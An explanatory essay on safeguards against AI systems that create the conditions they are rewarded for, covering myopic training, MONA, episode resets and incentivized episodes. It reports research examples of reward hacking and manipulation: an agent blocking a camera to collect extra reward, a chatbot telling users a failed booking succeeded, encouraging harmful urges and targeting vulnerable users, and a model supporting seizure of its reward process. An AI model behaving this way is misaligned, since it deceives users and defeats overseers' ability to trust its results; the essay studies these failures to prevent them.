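# Myopic training, episode resets and approval as safeguards against AI systems that create the conditions they are rewarded for

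## Systems that create the conditions they are rewarded for

A machine-learning system whose outputs affect the world can raise its score by getting better at its task or by changing the world so that the task gets easier. Suppose a news site uses a recommender, a program that picks the article at the top of each reader's page, and its engineers judge it by how accurately it predicts what readers will click. Its accuracy goes up if it learns more about the readers, but also if its choices make them more predictable. The engineers can't tell from the accuracy alone which happened.

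Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, describe two ways a recommender can change its audience. It can change who visits, because a site that runs inflammatory articles may attract people with extreme views and put off moderates. It can also change what visitors want, because people who have seen a false story once tend to find it more believable afterwards, and presumably take more interest in stories like it. The engineers specified accuracy as the goal without restricting how the system could achieve it, but Krueger and colleagues regard accuracy gained in these ways as a form of cheating in news recommendation.

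The two sources of accuracy can be written down separately. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, survey the study of predictions that influence what they predict. Write $\mathrm{Risk}(\theta, D)$ for the average error of a model $\theta$ on data $D$, write $D(\theta)$ for the data that arise once $\theta$ is in use, and let $\phi$ be the model in use today. Then

$$\mathrm{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)) = \mathrm{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi)) + \big[\mathrm{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)) - \mathrm{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi))\big].$$

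The first term on the right is the new model's error on readers as they are now. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing this error "learning". The bracketed term is the change in error that comes from the readers changing, and they call exploiting it "steering". If a new recommender would mispredict 30% of clicks among today's readers but only 20% once its own choices have changed the readership, the ten-point difference comes from steering. The equation is a tautology, as they point out, but it shows that a designer who judges the model only by the left-hand side rewards both learning and steering.

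A self-created reward condition is a state of the world, the data or the evaluator that a system brings about and that raises its score. The narrowed readership is one example. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) studies another, in which a language model writes tests for a programming problem, then writes the program, and is graded partly on those tests. The model can write tests that all have the same correct answer, which makes it trivial to write a program that passes. Krueger and colleagues mention a forecaster who holds an asset and drives up its price by publicly predicting a rise.

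Krueger and colleagues use the more general term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a learner changing its own inputs. A distributional shift is any change in the data a system encounters, and it is auto-induced when the algorithm's own behaviour causes it. If engineers train a crash predictor on summer data and then use it on snowy roads, the data shift, but the shift isn't auto-induced because the predictor didn't cause it.

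Such shifts can be harmless, or even the purpose of the system. Krueger and colleagues give the example of an alarm that warns drivers of an imminent collision. If it works, drivers brake and the predicted crashes don't happen, so the alarm has changed its own data in the way its designers wanted. A shift can also lower the system's score. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that a traffic forecast can make itself wrong, because drivers flock to the road it predicted would be empty.

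### Reward, episodes and the discount factor

Most of the argument about safeguards uses terms from reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a number called a reward, and learns to get more of it. The state is the situation at a given moment. For the recommender, it is who reads the site and what they like. The policy is the rule that turns what the system observes into an action. An episode is the stretch of interaction over which the training algorithm adds up reward and credits it to actions.

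Within an episode, the algorithm needs some way to weigh reward now against reward later. The usual device is a discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1. An action at step $i$ earns credit for

$$r_i + \gamma\, r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots$$

up to the end of the episode. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward two steps later counts for 81% of its face value. With $\gamma = 0$ only the reward for the present action counts, and researchers call such training myopic.

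Farquhar and colleagues define reward hacking as getting a high reward in a way the designer would not want if they understood it. A chatbot that flatters users because they rate flattery highly hacks its reward within a single reply. Creating the condition for a reward usually takes longer, because one action sets up the condition and a later one collects the reward. The training horizon therefore matters a great deal.

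A system can create the conditions it is rewarded for without hacking its reward. A delivery robot that recharges before a long trip sets up its own later success, and its owner wants it to. In ordinary reinforcement learning, designers want the system to steer towards better states. This becomes a problem when they wanted the score to rise by some other means.

### Why the behaviour is there

Suppose the news site's readership has narrowed and the recommender's accuracy has gone up. We can sort the possible accounts by how they explain the recommender's behaviour.

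In planned self-fulfilment, the system creates the condition because it, or the objective it was optimised for, takes the later reward into account. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar idea, ascribing intent to a system when it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. The paper also reports a stricter definition by co-author Henry Ashton, modelled on criminal law, which requires that the system had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. "Planned" is somewhat broader here than either definition. If training credits the writing of an easy test with the marks that the program later earns, the objective takes the later reward into account, whether or not anything inside the network represents those marks.

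Selected self-fulfilment requires no look ahead. For example, engineers might run a dozen recommenders, each on its own copy of the site and each trained only to predict the next click. Every week they replace the least accurate one with a copy of the most accurate. One recommender, because of its initial settings, happens to show articles they dislike to readers whose clicks are hard to predict. Those readers leave, the recommender's accuracy rises, and the engineers copy it. After a few months, most of the recommenders drive such readers away. No recommender computed that this would help, and its training did not reward it. The behaviour spread because it raised accuracy and the engineers copied the most accurate recommender.

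*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes a way to estimate this sort of pressure. It starts with a pattern of cognition inside a model, such as one that makes the model reach for trash whenever it sees trash. The next steps are to work out which actions the pattern would lead to, and then how far those actions would cause the pattern to gain influence once the model is deployed. The result measures how strongly training selects the pattern. This method doesn't require knowing whether the pattern involves any foresight of these effects.

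The remaining case is incidental self-fulfilment, where the system changes its own reward conditions although training does not favour the change for the reward it brings. Retraining can cause this. Each month the engineers fit a new model to last month's clicks, taking those clicks as given. The model then influences the readers, who produce the next month's clicks. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show that under certain mathematical conditions this loop settles at a model that is optimal on the data it produces. They compare such points to echo chambers, because the data the model observes there never contradict it. But retraining does not search for readers whose clicks are easier to predict, and a different model may well have a lower error on the data it would produce.

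All three explanations can end with the same readership and the same accuracy. Engineers can tell them apart by changing the training and checking whether the narrowing disappears. If it disappears under myopic training, where later rewards don't count, planning in the wide sense caused it. If it persists under myopic training but disappears when the engineers stop copying the winners, selection caused it. If it survives both changes, it is probably incidental, although some other part of the training process could still be selecting for it. Looking inside the system for a plan is harder because, as Carroll and colleagues note, any model of the world a language model has is implicit and not readily accessible.

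### Present, hidden, revealed and pursued incentives

The word "incentive" can refer to the situation, the training method or the finished system, so using it tends to confuse these cases. Krueger and colleagues use four terms to distinguish them.

A task creates an incentive for a behaviour to the extent that the behaviour would raise performance on the task. On the news site, there is an incentive to drive readers away whenever some types of reader are easier to predict than others.

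An incentive is revealed to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would come to perform the rewarded behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise it is hidden. A myopic algorithm may hide the incentive to drive readers away, because its updates do not take into account how a recommendation affects the later readership. The weekly copying of the best recommender is an outer loop, a process that compares whole models or training settings and keeps the better ones. An inner loop updates a single model from that model's own experience. The readers' departure affects the comparison between models, so the outer loop can reveal the incentive even when the inner loop hides it.

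Finally, a learner pursues an incentive if it performs the behaviour. It may not pursue an incentive even when training reveals it. Predicting which articles will drive readers away could be too difficult, or the learner could gain accuracy in some other way instead. So if a recommender does not alter its readership, that alone does not show whether its training method hides the incentive or the model is too weak to pursue it. If the model is too weak, a bigger one trained in the same way could behave quite differently.

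Hiding an incentive also differs from removing it. Carroll and colleagues give two examples of removal: restricting the system's actions so that they no longer affect people, or penalising influence heavily enough that the system no longer gains from it. To hide an incentive, designers can optimise the system as if its outputs had no effect on some part of the user's state, although the effect remains and the system could still gain from it. Researchers do something similar with test data in ordinary machine learning. A model would score better if it were fitted to the test set, so they keep the test set out of its training.

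Hiding the incentive is worrying because it depends on details of the training method that engineers may not know they are relying on. Krueger and colleagues warn that a seemingly innocuous change to the learning algorithm can reveal the incentive, even if the performance measure stays the same. In a simulated news site, for instance, they found that the readership shifted faster after they added an outer loop to the training method.

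Hiding an incentive is also weaker than forbidding the behaviour, and Krueger and colleagues think this is often an advantage. People change their minds for good reasons, for example because an article contained strong evidence. A recommender with no incentive to alter its readers' opinions still allows such changes, whereas one rewarded for keeping opinions fixed would score better by withholding the article. However, the unwanted behaviour may still occur incidentally. Farquhar and colleagues say the same of their own training method, which removes the incentive for multi-step reward hacks but does not guarantee that a model never performs one.

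Carroll and colleagues argue that an incentive is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation. A system may fail to learn manipulation that would be rewarded, and a system with random initial settings could, with minute probability, manipulate people as effectively as possible without any incentive. But they expect training incentives to account for a significant portion of the manipulative behaviour that systems learn in practice. If they are right, managing incentives is very useful, even though it can't prove whether any single action is manipulative.

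### A game against one's own previous move

Krueger and colleagues wanted to test whether a training method hides an incentive, using an environment so simple that any learner would pursue the incentive if it were revealed. One of their tests adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a standard game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In their version, the learner plays each round against its own move from the previous round.

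| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1/2 | 0 |
| Defect | −1/2 | −1 |

In either row, defecting gives a reward 1/2 higher than cooperating does, and in either column the reward is 1 higher if the previous move was to cooperate. Each act of cooperation therefore lowers the current reward by 1/2 and raises the next one by 1.

A learner that always cooperates stays in the top right cell and averages 0 per round, while one that always defects stays in the bottom left and averages −1/2, even though it makes the higher-paying move every round. Defecting once and then returning to cooperation yields 1/2 followed by −1, which is 1/2 less in total than steady cooperation. A learner that cooperates with a fixed probability $p$ averages $(p-1)/2$ per round in the long run, so cooperating more often always raises its average.

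The state is the learner's previous move, so the learner creates it. In the news site example, the state is the readership that yesterday's recommendations left behind. Defecting means making the best prediction for today's readers, while cooperating means accepting a worse prediction today so that tomorrow's readers are easier to predict.

Defection is the desired behaviour in this test, contrary to the usual moral of the prisoner's dilemma, because it is short-sighted. Cooperation represents investing in later reward conditions. A learner passes if it mostly defects and fails if it mostly cooperates. Cooperation is not bad in itself, and it earns more over many rounds. But the designers set the discount factor to zero because they wanted a system that would leave its future conditions alone, and a learner that cooperates anyway shows that the setting did not produce one.

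The learner is also extremely simple. It does not observe its previous move, and in the main version of the test its whole policy is one adjustable number that sets the probability of defecting, so it cannot plan. Krueger and colleagues nevertheless found that some training set-ups with a discount factor of zero produced mostly cooperative learners, so the training must have caused the cooperation.

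### Three safeguards

Myopic training credits an action only with immediate or near-term reward. In the game, it counts the 1/2 that a system loses by cooperating but leaves out the 1 that it gains on the next round. A reset returns the environment, and any memory the system has, to a starting state that earlier actions did not influence, so a recommender would meet its original readers again in each new episode. In approval-based training, an overseer rates each action by how good it seems before its results are known. A model that writes an easy test is therefore rewarded only if the overseer thinks the test is good, and it gets no credit for the marks that the test later makes possible.

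## Short-horizon objectives and the motive to plan ahead

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the discounted sum $r_i + \gamma\, r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots$, while myopic training credits it with only the immediate reward $r_i$. If a system creates a condition now and collects the reward later, that reward appears only in the terms after $r_i$, so myopic training doesn't credit the action that created the condition.

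In the game against one's own previous move, cooperating lowers the current reward by 1/2 and raises the next by 1. It therefore changes the discounted sum of rewards by $-1/2 + \gamma$, which is positive only if $\gamma$ is greater than 1/2. Each act of cooperation adds 0.4 to the sum when $\gamma = 0.9$, but subtracts 0.1 when $\gamma = 0.4$ and 1/2 when $\gamma = 0$.

The same reasoning covers any condition that costs $c$ to create and pays $B$ once, $d$ steps later. Creating it pays if $\gamma^d B > c$, which means

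$$\gamma > (c/B)^{1/d}.$$

If the payoff is twice the cost, the threshold for $\gamma$ is 0.5 for a delay of one step and about 0.93 for a delay of ten. So delay makes the investment less attractive, but a large payoff can make up for a long delay. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a payoff of twice the cost is worth pursuing up to 6 steps ahead, and a payoff of a thousand times the cost up to 65 steps ahead.

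Some conditions increase reward at every later step. For example, once the recommender has driven away a reader whose clicks are hard to predict, its predictions are slightly more accurate every day. If the gain is $b$ per step from the next step onwards, indefinitely, then creating the condition increases total discounted reward when $\gamma > c/(b+c)$, where $c$ is the immediate loss of reward from creating it. A daily gain of a tenth of $c$ is enough if $\gamma$ is above about 0.91.

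A discount factor between 0 and 1 weakens the motive to plan ahead without limiting how far ahead the planning can reach. A hard cut-off does limit it. If the objective counts only the next five rewards, a payoff on the sixth step is worth nothing to the learner, however large it is. But without discounting, a hard cut-off gives no protection within those five steps. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 amounts to a hard cut-off after the current reward.

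All of this assumes that creating the condition means giving up some immediate reward, $c$. If $c$ is zero, a myopic learner is indifferent, and if the action that creates the condition also earns the most immediate reward, the learner will take it. For example, if clicks on inflammatory articles are the easiest to predict and those articles also put off moderate readers, a recommender with $\gamma = 0$ will narrow its readership anyway, through incidental self-fulfilment. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a short-sighted learner can complete the first half of a reward hack by chance in this way and then finish it. They consider this much less dangerous than a learner that searches for such hacks, because long hacks that look good but aren't are hard to find by chance.

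### Control incentives

Farquhar and colleagues propose Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), which trains a system on the immediate reward for each action plus an overseer's estimate of how useful that action will be later. They show what the myopic half achieves with causal influence diagrams, graphs with a node for each action, state and reward and an arrow wherever one directly influences another. The reward nodes that the objective counts are called "utility" nodes.

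An agent has a control incentive on a node if it could get more utility by controlling that node directly. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram with a single decision admits a control incentive on a node $X$ exactly when some path of arrows runs from the decision through $X$ to a utility node.

Theorem 3.1 of the MONA paper applies this test to an action $a_i$. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, every later reward $r_j$ is a utility node, and the diagram contains the path

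$$a_i \rightarrow s_i \rightarrow s_{i+1} \rightarrow \dots \rightarrow s_j \rightarrow r_j.$$

(Here $s_i$ is the state through which the action produces its immediate reward.) The agent therefore has a control incentive on every state and every reward up to the end of the episode. Under MONA, only the immediate reward and the overseer's estimate are utility nodes. The action still affects later states, but no path leads from those states to a utility node, so the agent has a control incentive only on $s_i$, its immediate reward and the overseer's estimate.

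Farquhar and colleagues conclude that an agent could know how to set up an undetectable reward hack and still not do so, because later rewards don't affect its choice at that moment. It may still gain by misleading the overseer about its present action.

The theorem only distinguishes between some incentive and none, so it is cruder than the threshold on $\gamma$. In the game, a learner with $\gamma = 0.4$ has a control incentive on the next state, since it would gain if it could set that state without giving up any reward. It still defects because cooperating sacrifices too much reward. Lowering $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.4 therefore changes the learner's behaviour but leaves the incentive in place. A game with a bigger payoff would bring cooperation back at $\gamma = 0.4$, but no payoff is big enough to do so at $\gamma = 0$.

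The diagram also shows only what the objective counts for a single decision. It omits any outer loop that compares whole models, and such a loop led some learners that Krueger and colleagues trained with $\gamma = 0$ to cooperate.

### Windows of more than one step

Designers may want some foresight from the system without opening the whole episode to it. Farquhar and colleagues propose an intermediate objective with a hard cut-off after $M$ further steps:

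$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i}^{i+M} \gamma^{j-i}\, r^I_j\Big] + r^A_{i+M+1}.$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the ways the episode could go, the $r^I$ are the rewards from the environment, and $r^A$ is the overseer's judgement at the end of the window. A larger $M$ usually makes the system more capable and gives it more opportunities to hack the reward.

Farquhar and colleagues warn that when $M$ is above 1, rewards beyond the cut-off still have an indirect effect. They shape what the system does at later steps, and those actions affect the rewards inside the window.

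A delivery robot with $M = 2$, no discounting and no overseer can call the lift at step 1, for a penalty of 0.3. It crosses the lobby at step 2, and at step 3 it can go upstairs, for a penalty of 1 on foot or 0.2 by lift. Delivering the parcel at step 4 gives a reward of 5. The delivery is outside the window for step 1 but inside the window for step 3, so the robot will go upstairs at step 3. Given that, calling the lift reduces the total penalty inside the first window from 1 to 0.5, so the robot calls it. If the delivery gave no reward, the robot would stay downstairs and not call the lift, so the reward at step 4 changes the action at step 1.

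Farquhar and colleagues find these dynamics hard to predict, though they expect them to be more benign than optimising for the whole episode directly. They also show that looking further ahead doesn't always help, using a three-step problem in which a learner that counts one reward ends up with a total of 91, while a learner that counts two takes a different path and ends up with −91.

### Camera Dropbox

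To see how the horizon affects reward hacking, Farquhar and colleagues used Camera Dropbox, a simulated world based on a toy model that Stuart Armstrong described in 2015. It is a four-by-four grid containing an agent, two boxes, and a hole in the bottom left corner. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 at every step. A camera at the right-hand end of the bottom row points along the row towards the hole. The episode ends when the camera detects a box going in, or after 50 steps.

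The designers want the agent to push in one box. But the agent can first push a box into the camera's line of sight, then push both boxes into the hole and collect a reward of 2. By blocking the camera, the agent creates the condition for its extra reward. This takes a few extra steps, each with a penalty of 0.01. The penalty for a full episode of 50 steps is only 0.5, so an agent that counts reward over the whole episode always does better by blocking the camera if it has time to push in both boxes.

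Farquhar and colleagues computed the agent's behaviour with value iteration, an algorithm that works backwards. Its first pass finds the best reward in one step, its second pass uses that result to find the best total over two steps, and so on. Stopping after a given number of passes gives an agent with a horizon of that many steps. They tried every horizon from 1, which counts only the current reward, to 50.

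An agent with a horizon of 1 has no reason to prefer one move over another unless it can push a box into the hole on its next move, because every other move carries the same 0.01 penalty. Farquhar and colleagues therefore added a guidance term to stand in for an overseer's approval. They wrote a corrected reward that gives 1 for the first box and subtracts 1 for each further box, and computed the best policy for it. The guidance term was that policy's expected total reward from each position onwards.

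With accurate guidance, the agent with a horizon of 1 pushed in one box and left the camera alone. Agents with longer horizons were increasingly likely to block the camera. The guidance was the same at every horizon, so the longer horizon must have caused the change.

Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to the guidance to imitate a less reliable overseer. Agents needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons were long enough for agents to perform strongly and short enough for them to avoid hacking altogether. Agents with no guidance needed a longer horizon to solve the task, though they avoided the hack better than agents with very noisy guidance did. The short horizon thus keeps the agent away from the camera, and the guidance helps it reach the hole.

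The longest safe horizon depends on how long the hack takes. In a variant with four semi-transparent boxes, the agent had to put one, two or three of them in front of the camera to block it. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared. Designers of a real system wouldn't know the length of the shortest hack, so they would have to estimate it conservatively.

Farquhar and colleagues repeated the comparison with neural networks, using a common training algorithm called proximal policy optimisation. For the myopic version, they cut each recorded episode into one-step episodes, added accurate guidance to the reward, and trained as usual. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the final figures from the data they released:

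| Behaviour at the end of training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Myopic training with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 91.5% | 0.0% |
| Intended behaviour | 7.7% | 99.9% |

Heath took these figures from the released data and did not retrain the networks, so they are not an independent replication.

A myopic agent might score 0.0% only because it never came across the hack. To check this, Farquhar and colleagues started with a network that already blocked the camera every time and trained it myopically. It unlearned the hack and learned to push in a single box, in about as many training steps as a new network needed. So the method removes the reinforcement for the hack and works even when the agent has already found it. This is strong evidence for the mechanism, but it comes from an environment where the researchers could compute perfect guidance because they already knew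 the right solution.

### Hacks that fit inside one step

In single-step reward hacking, an undesired action earns a high reward by itself. In the multi-step kind, an undesired strategy earns a high return through at least two necessary steps, none of which is enough alone. Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA to prevent multi-step reward hacking and say it cannot fix the single-step kind.

The effect of myopic training therefore depends on where one step ends and the next begins. A step, in their sense, ends when the system receives a reward or some response from the environment that it could react to. If the model in the earlier example writes its tests in one step and its program in the next, myopic training gives the tests no credit for the marks that the program earns. If the engineers had the model write both in a single output and graded them together, the same trick would be a single-step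 hack, and setting $\gamma$ to 0 would not prevent it. Even with two steps, the model can cheat within the second by writing a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer.

Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to choose the largest step they can evaluate accurately, and to keep it safely smaller than any step in which the system could do unacceptable damage. That step could be long for a weak system, but they think it might have to be so short for a much more capable one that it becomes a serious constraint.

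A lot can go wrong within one or two steps when chatbots are trained on their users' ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users. The chatbot had already had safety training and, apart from some cases of bad advice, behaved almost entirely well at the start. Within a few rounds of training on ratings, it had learned harmful behaviour in all four settings they tried.

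In two of these settings, each conversation was a single exchange. In one, users described a harmful urge, such as a craving for drugs, and the chatbot learned to encourage it. In the other, users asked about politics, and the chatbot learned to agree strongly with whatever views it inferred from the question. Because each conversation had only one reply to reward, discount factors of 0 and 1 give the same objective, so myopic training would have changed nothing.

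The third setting had two exchanges, but the chatbot often needed only one to get a good rating. Users asked it to book a ticket, the booking tool failed, and the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. Users couldn't see the error, so they believed they had a ticket and rated the chatbot well. The chatbot's reply created the condition it was rewarded for, a satisfied and misinformed user, and that user's rating rewarded it immediately.

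In the fourth setting, users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking, and then decided. Williams and colleagues set up the simulation so that users who went ahead had a good experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, so more users went ahead. This is a multi-step hack, because one reply creates the condition for a higher rating later. Crediting each reply only with its own rating might have helped. Williams and colleagues tried two other remedies. Mixing safety data into the training reduced the harm only slightly, and it improved the chatbot's results on safety evaluations, which could give false reassurance. Using another language model to filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

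Williams and colleagues also varied the share of users who would reward bad advice. Even when it was only 2%, the chatbot learned to recognise those users from hints about their character and encourage their harmful urges, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A developer who looked at average behaviour would probably miss this.

These results come from simulated users, whom the researchers instructed to reward bad behaviour, and from a model that is now old and small. They show that models can learn such behaviour in training when some raters reward it, but not how many real users would reward it. It is also unclear how much sycophancy, a milder problem, comes from ratings. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence on both sides. In preference data that Anthropic collected, matching the user's views was among the features that best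 predicted which answer people preferred, so training on such preferences should encourage sycophancy. However, one earlier study found sycophancy in models before any such training. Another researcher could not reproduce this on OpenAI's models. If some sycophancy does arise before that training, a shorter reward horizon will not remove it either.

Multi-step hacks matter more when systems work through long tasks by themselves. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes many agents' shortcuts to developers who reward only the final result and leave the steps in between unconstrained. It lists MONA among the possible remedies. But a developer who uses MONA on a long task needs the foresight to judge each step as it comes.

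### Myopic training and far-sighted models

A model trained on a myopic objective can still think about later events, because the objective restricts only what training gives credit for. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, an online essay, gives the example of a language model that predicts the next move in a chess game. The model earns credit only for that prediction, but to get it right it may have to work out how the opponent would respond several moves later.

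The essay also points out that a next-word objective is less myopic than it appears. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, later predictions reuse the results of earlier computation, and training adjusts the earlier computation to make it more useful for them. The model may then give up a little accuracy on the next word to prepare for a harder one later. The essay reports informal experiments, without figures, that blocked this adjustment in four models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and compared them with four ordinary ones. Blocking it reduced performance minimally in the smallest model and more in larger ones. Preparing for a later word is different from changing what that word will be. When the training text already exists, the model's predictions cannot make the rest of it easier to predict.

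The AI researcher Richard Ngo made a more general argument in 2020. A myopic learner gets no credit for later outcomes, so to teach it anything useful over the long run, the overseer has to include an estimate of those outcomes in the immediate reward. Ngo argued that the learner then does best by estimating the same outcomes itself, so training will tend to reinforce whatever long-term reasoning helps it make those estimates.

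We can watch this happen in the game. Suppose an overseer scores each move by the discounted total it leads to, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and the best possible play afterwards:

| Previous move | Score for defecting now | Score for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −0.4 | 0 |
| Defect | −1.4 | −1 |

For example, defecting after a cooperative move earns 1/2 immediately. The best continuation is to cooperate on the next move for a reward of −1, discounted to −0.9, and then keep cooperating for 0 each time, so defecting scores −0.4 in total. A learner trained on these scores with its own discount factor set to 0 will cooperate every time, just as a far-sighted learner would on the original payoffs.

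The conversion also works in the other direction. Take any scoring rule $M(s,a)$ that depends only on the state and the action, and define the reward

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a'),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. A far-sighted learner trained on $R$ has the same best actions as a myopic learner trained on $M$. Applied to the table, the formula gives back the payoffs of the game: for defecting after cooperation, $-0.4 - 0.9 \times (-1) = 1/2$. Ngo concluded that myopia by itself makes no inherent difference to whether a system learns dangerous long-term behaviour.

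Farquhar and colleagues similarly prove that their method, MONA, produces a policy that is optimal for a reward over the whole episode if the overseer's estimates are ideal for that reward. Their agent therefore left the camera alone partly because they computed its guidance from the corrected reward. If they had computed the guidance in the same way from the flawed reward, which is given for both boxes, an agent with a horizon of 1 would have learned to block the camera.

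MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) is meant to let a myopically trained model act on long-term considerations, with the foresight coming from the overseer's approval. Ordinary training reinforces any strategy that ends in high reward, including strategies that no human understands. MONA reinforces a strategy for its later benefits only if the overseer could see them beforehand. The model may be able to think of an opaque plan, but the plan earns no extra approval and probably takes some effort to carry out, so training gives the model no reason to adopt it.

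This reply is compatible with Ngo's equivalence, because he assumed that the learner cannot interfere with the training set-up. He granted that ordinary and myopic training can have sharply different effects if the learner can interfere. If a system can inflate its reward at certain later steps, ordinary training teaches it to head for those steps, while myopic training doesn't systematically do so. But he doubted that this would matter much in practice. He thought a system was unlikely to stumble on a way to tamper with its training code, so one that did tamper would already have wanted to. On manipulation, he argued that an overseer who predicts a plan in enough detail to judge it may also be swayed by its manipulative parts.

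The disagreement is about whether overseers can judge plans well enough to train a capable system without also endorsing bad plans. Ngo expected that any overseer able to train a capable system this way would also risk endorsing bad plans. Farquhar and colleagues accept a loss of capability instead. They say that MONA would have struggled to produce AlphaGo's "Move 37" because no overseer would have approved it in advance. The move looked like a blunder to expert Go players but turned out to be brilliant. This loss seems reasonable where a hidden failure would be very harmful, but Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend accepting it for today's systems.

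Neither side claims that short-sighted training guarantees short-sighted goals. Carlsmith argues in *Scheming AIs* that training a model to pursue long-term goals makes it more likely to care about what happens after the episode, even if the training uses short episodes to produce long-term optimisation. Farquhar and colleagues also mention that if developers succeed in giving a model a stable character, that character may lead it to pursue reward hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged.

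## Episode resets and what they must erase

A reset undoes the effects of an action, which myopic training leaves in place. After a reset, a recommender that drove moderate readers away yesterday gains nothing from it today, regardless of how its training counts reward.

### What stops when an episode ends

"The end of an episode" can mean three events: the training algorithm stops crediting earlier actions with later reward, the engineers restore the environment, or they clear the system's memory. When a simple chess program trains by playing games, all three happen at once. The algorithm credits each move only with that game's result, the pieces go back to their starting squares, and the program carries no notes into the next game. But each event can also happen without the other two.

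In the game against one's own previous move, an algorithm with $\gamma = 0$ stops crediting a move after one round, but the move still becomes the state for the next round. Similarly, the one-step episodes in Camera Dropbox left the boxes wherever the agent had pushed them.

A reset that restores only the environment can leave an agent with a reason to sacrifice one episode for later ones. Suppose a coding agent makes ten attempts at a problem, each on a fresh copy of the project. It keeps its notes throughout, and its developers train it on the total score. The agent may then do best by using its first attempt to learn how the tests work instead of trying to solve the problem, because the notes survive and training also credits that attempt for the later scores.

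Engineers can also clear only the memory. A delivery robot's owners might wipe its memory every night, leave its battery as it is, and train it on the whole week's deliveries. Training will then favour parking at the charger in the evening, even though the robot won't remember doing so the next morning. A notes file on the robot's disk could count as memory or as environment, but the label doesn't matter as long as the reset erases the file.

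### The episode that training acts on

Designers can be wrong about how far into the future their training incentives extend. In *Two concepts of an "episode"*, Carlsmith distinguishes the "intuitive episode" from the "incentivized episode". The intuitive episode is a natural-seeming unit, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user, that designers choose to call an episode and reward at its end. The incentivized episode is the period after an action in which training directly pressures the model to care about the action's consequences.

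The pressure has to be causal, meaning that a consequence occurs and a later update to the model depends on it. Carlsmith doesn't count cases where a supervisor predicts a consequence and rewards the action in advance. If training ran from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivized episode could be much shorter than six months but not longer, because no update depended on anything that happened after 1 July.

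On the news site, the engineers might think of a day's traffic as an episode, while the algorithm credits each recommendation with a single click. But because the most accurate recommender is copied every week, the training process as a whole responds to what a recommendation does to the readership over a week or more.

In Carlsmith's example, an agent can either take 1 unit of reward each day or give 10 units to the next day's agent. Its designers call each day an episode, but if training pushes the agent to give, the incentivized episode is longer than a day. Whether training does this depends on the algorithm. Carlsmith thinks training can keep the incentivized episode to one day even when the agent could gain by giving up reward today, and that this may well be the default. But he points to experiments by Krueger and colleagues in which some nominally myopic learners cooperated.

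Carlsmith gives some reasons why the two kinds of episode often coincide. The designers may give the reward at the end of the intuitive episode, the environment may reset there, or the model's actions may have no obvious way of affecting later episodes. The last reason is weak, because the actions could still affect later episodes in a way that isn't obvious to the designers.

A commenter on the essay called the incentivized episode a confused concept and argued that some of Carlsmith's conclusions about goals that extend beyond the episode are invalid because they rely on it. The commenter thought Carlsmith might have to weaken such a conclusion from "this can't happen, by definition" to "this should be rare". Carlsmith concedes that the incentivized episode is hard to define and measure, and he worries that readers will confuse it with the intuitive one and feel safer than they should.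 He recommends examining the details of the training process and then running experiments. The concept seems useful as a question to ask about a training process, but designers can't answer it by choosing where their code ends an episode.

Longer episodes also give a model time to create more of the conditions it is rewarded for. Carlsmith considers a model trained on month-long episodes that cares only about its reward within each one. It would have an incentive to support an attempt to seize control of the reward process, provided the attempt increased its reward within the month.

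### When a reset is complete

To remove the motive for preparing later episodes, a reset has to cover everything through which one episode could affect the score in the next. Write $A_k$ for the system's actions in episode $k$, and $S_{k+1}$ for the starting state of the next episode, including the environment, the system's memory and the evaluator. The reset is complete if

$$P(S_{k+1} = s \mid A_k = a) = P(S_{k+1} = s)$$

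for every starting state $s$ and every course of action $a$ open to the system, including those it has not tried yet. In words, the next starting state is statistically independent of what the system does now. It doesn't have to be the same state every time. A chess program can start each game from a random position, as long as its earlier moves tell us nothing about which position comes up.

Evaluators can carry the effects of one episode into the next, which is easy to overlook. If the same person rates every conversation, and an earlier one convinced them that long answers are better, they bring that opinion to the next one even though the chat window is empty.

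Independence also requires slightly more than a lack of influence. Suppose engineers give a system easy starting states early in training and hard ones later, on a fixed schedule. The system can't affect the schedule, but its early habits coincide with the easy states, and some learning rules will attribute the high scores to those habits.

When the reset is complete, preparing later episodes doesn't improve performance, so the incentive to prepare them is what Krueger and colleagues call absent. They say the same about supervised learning in which every example comes independently from one fixed distribution, because a model's predictions can't change the next example. An outer loop can reveal the incentive that myopic training only hides, but it has no such incentive to reveal when the reset is complete.

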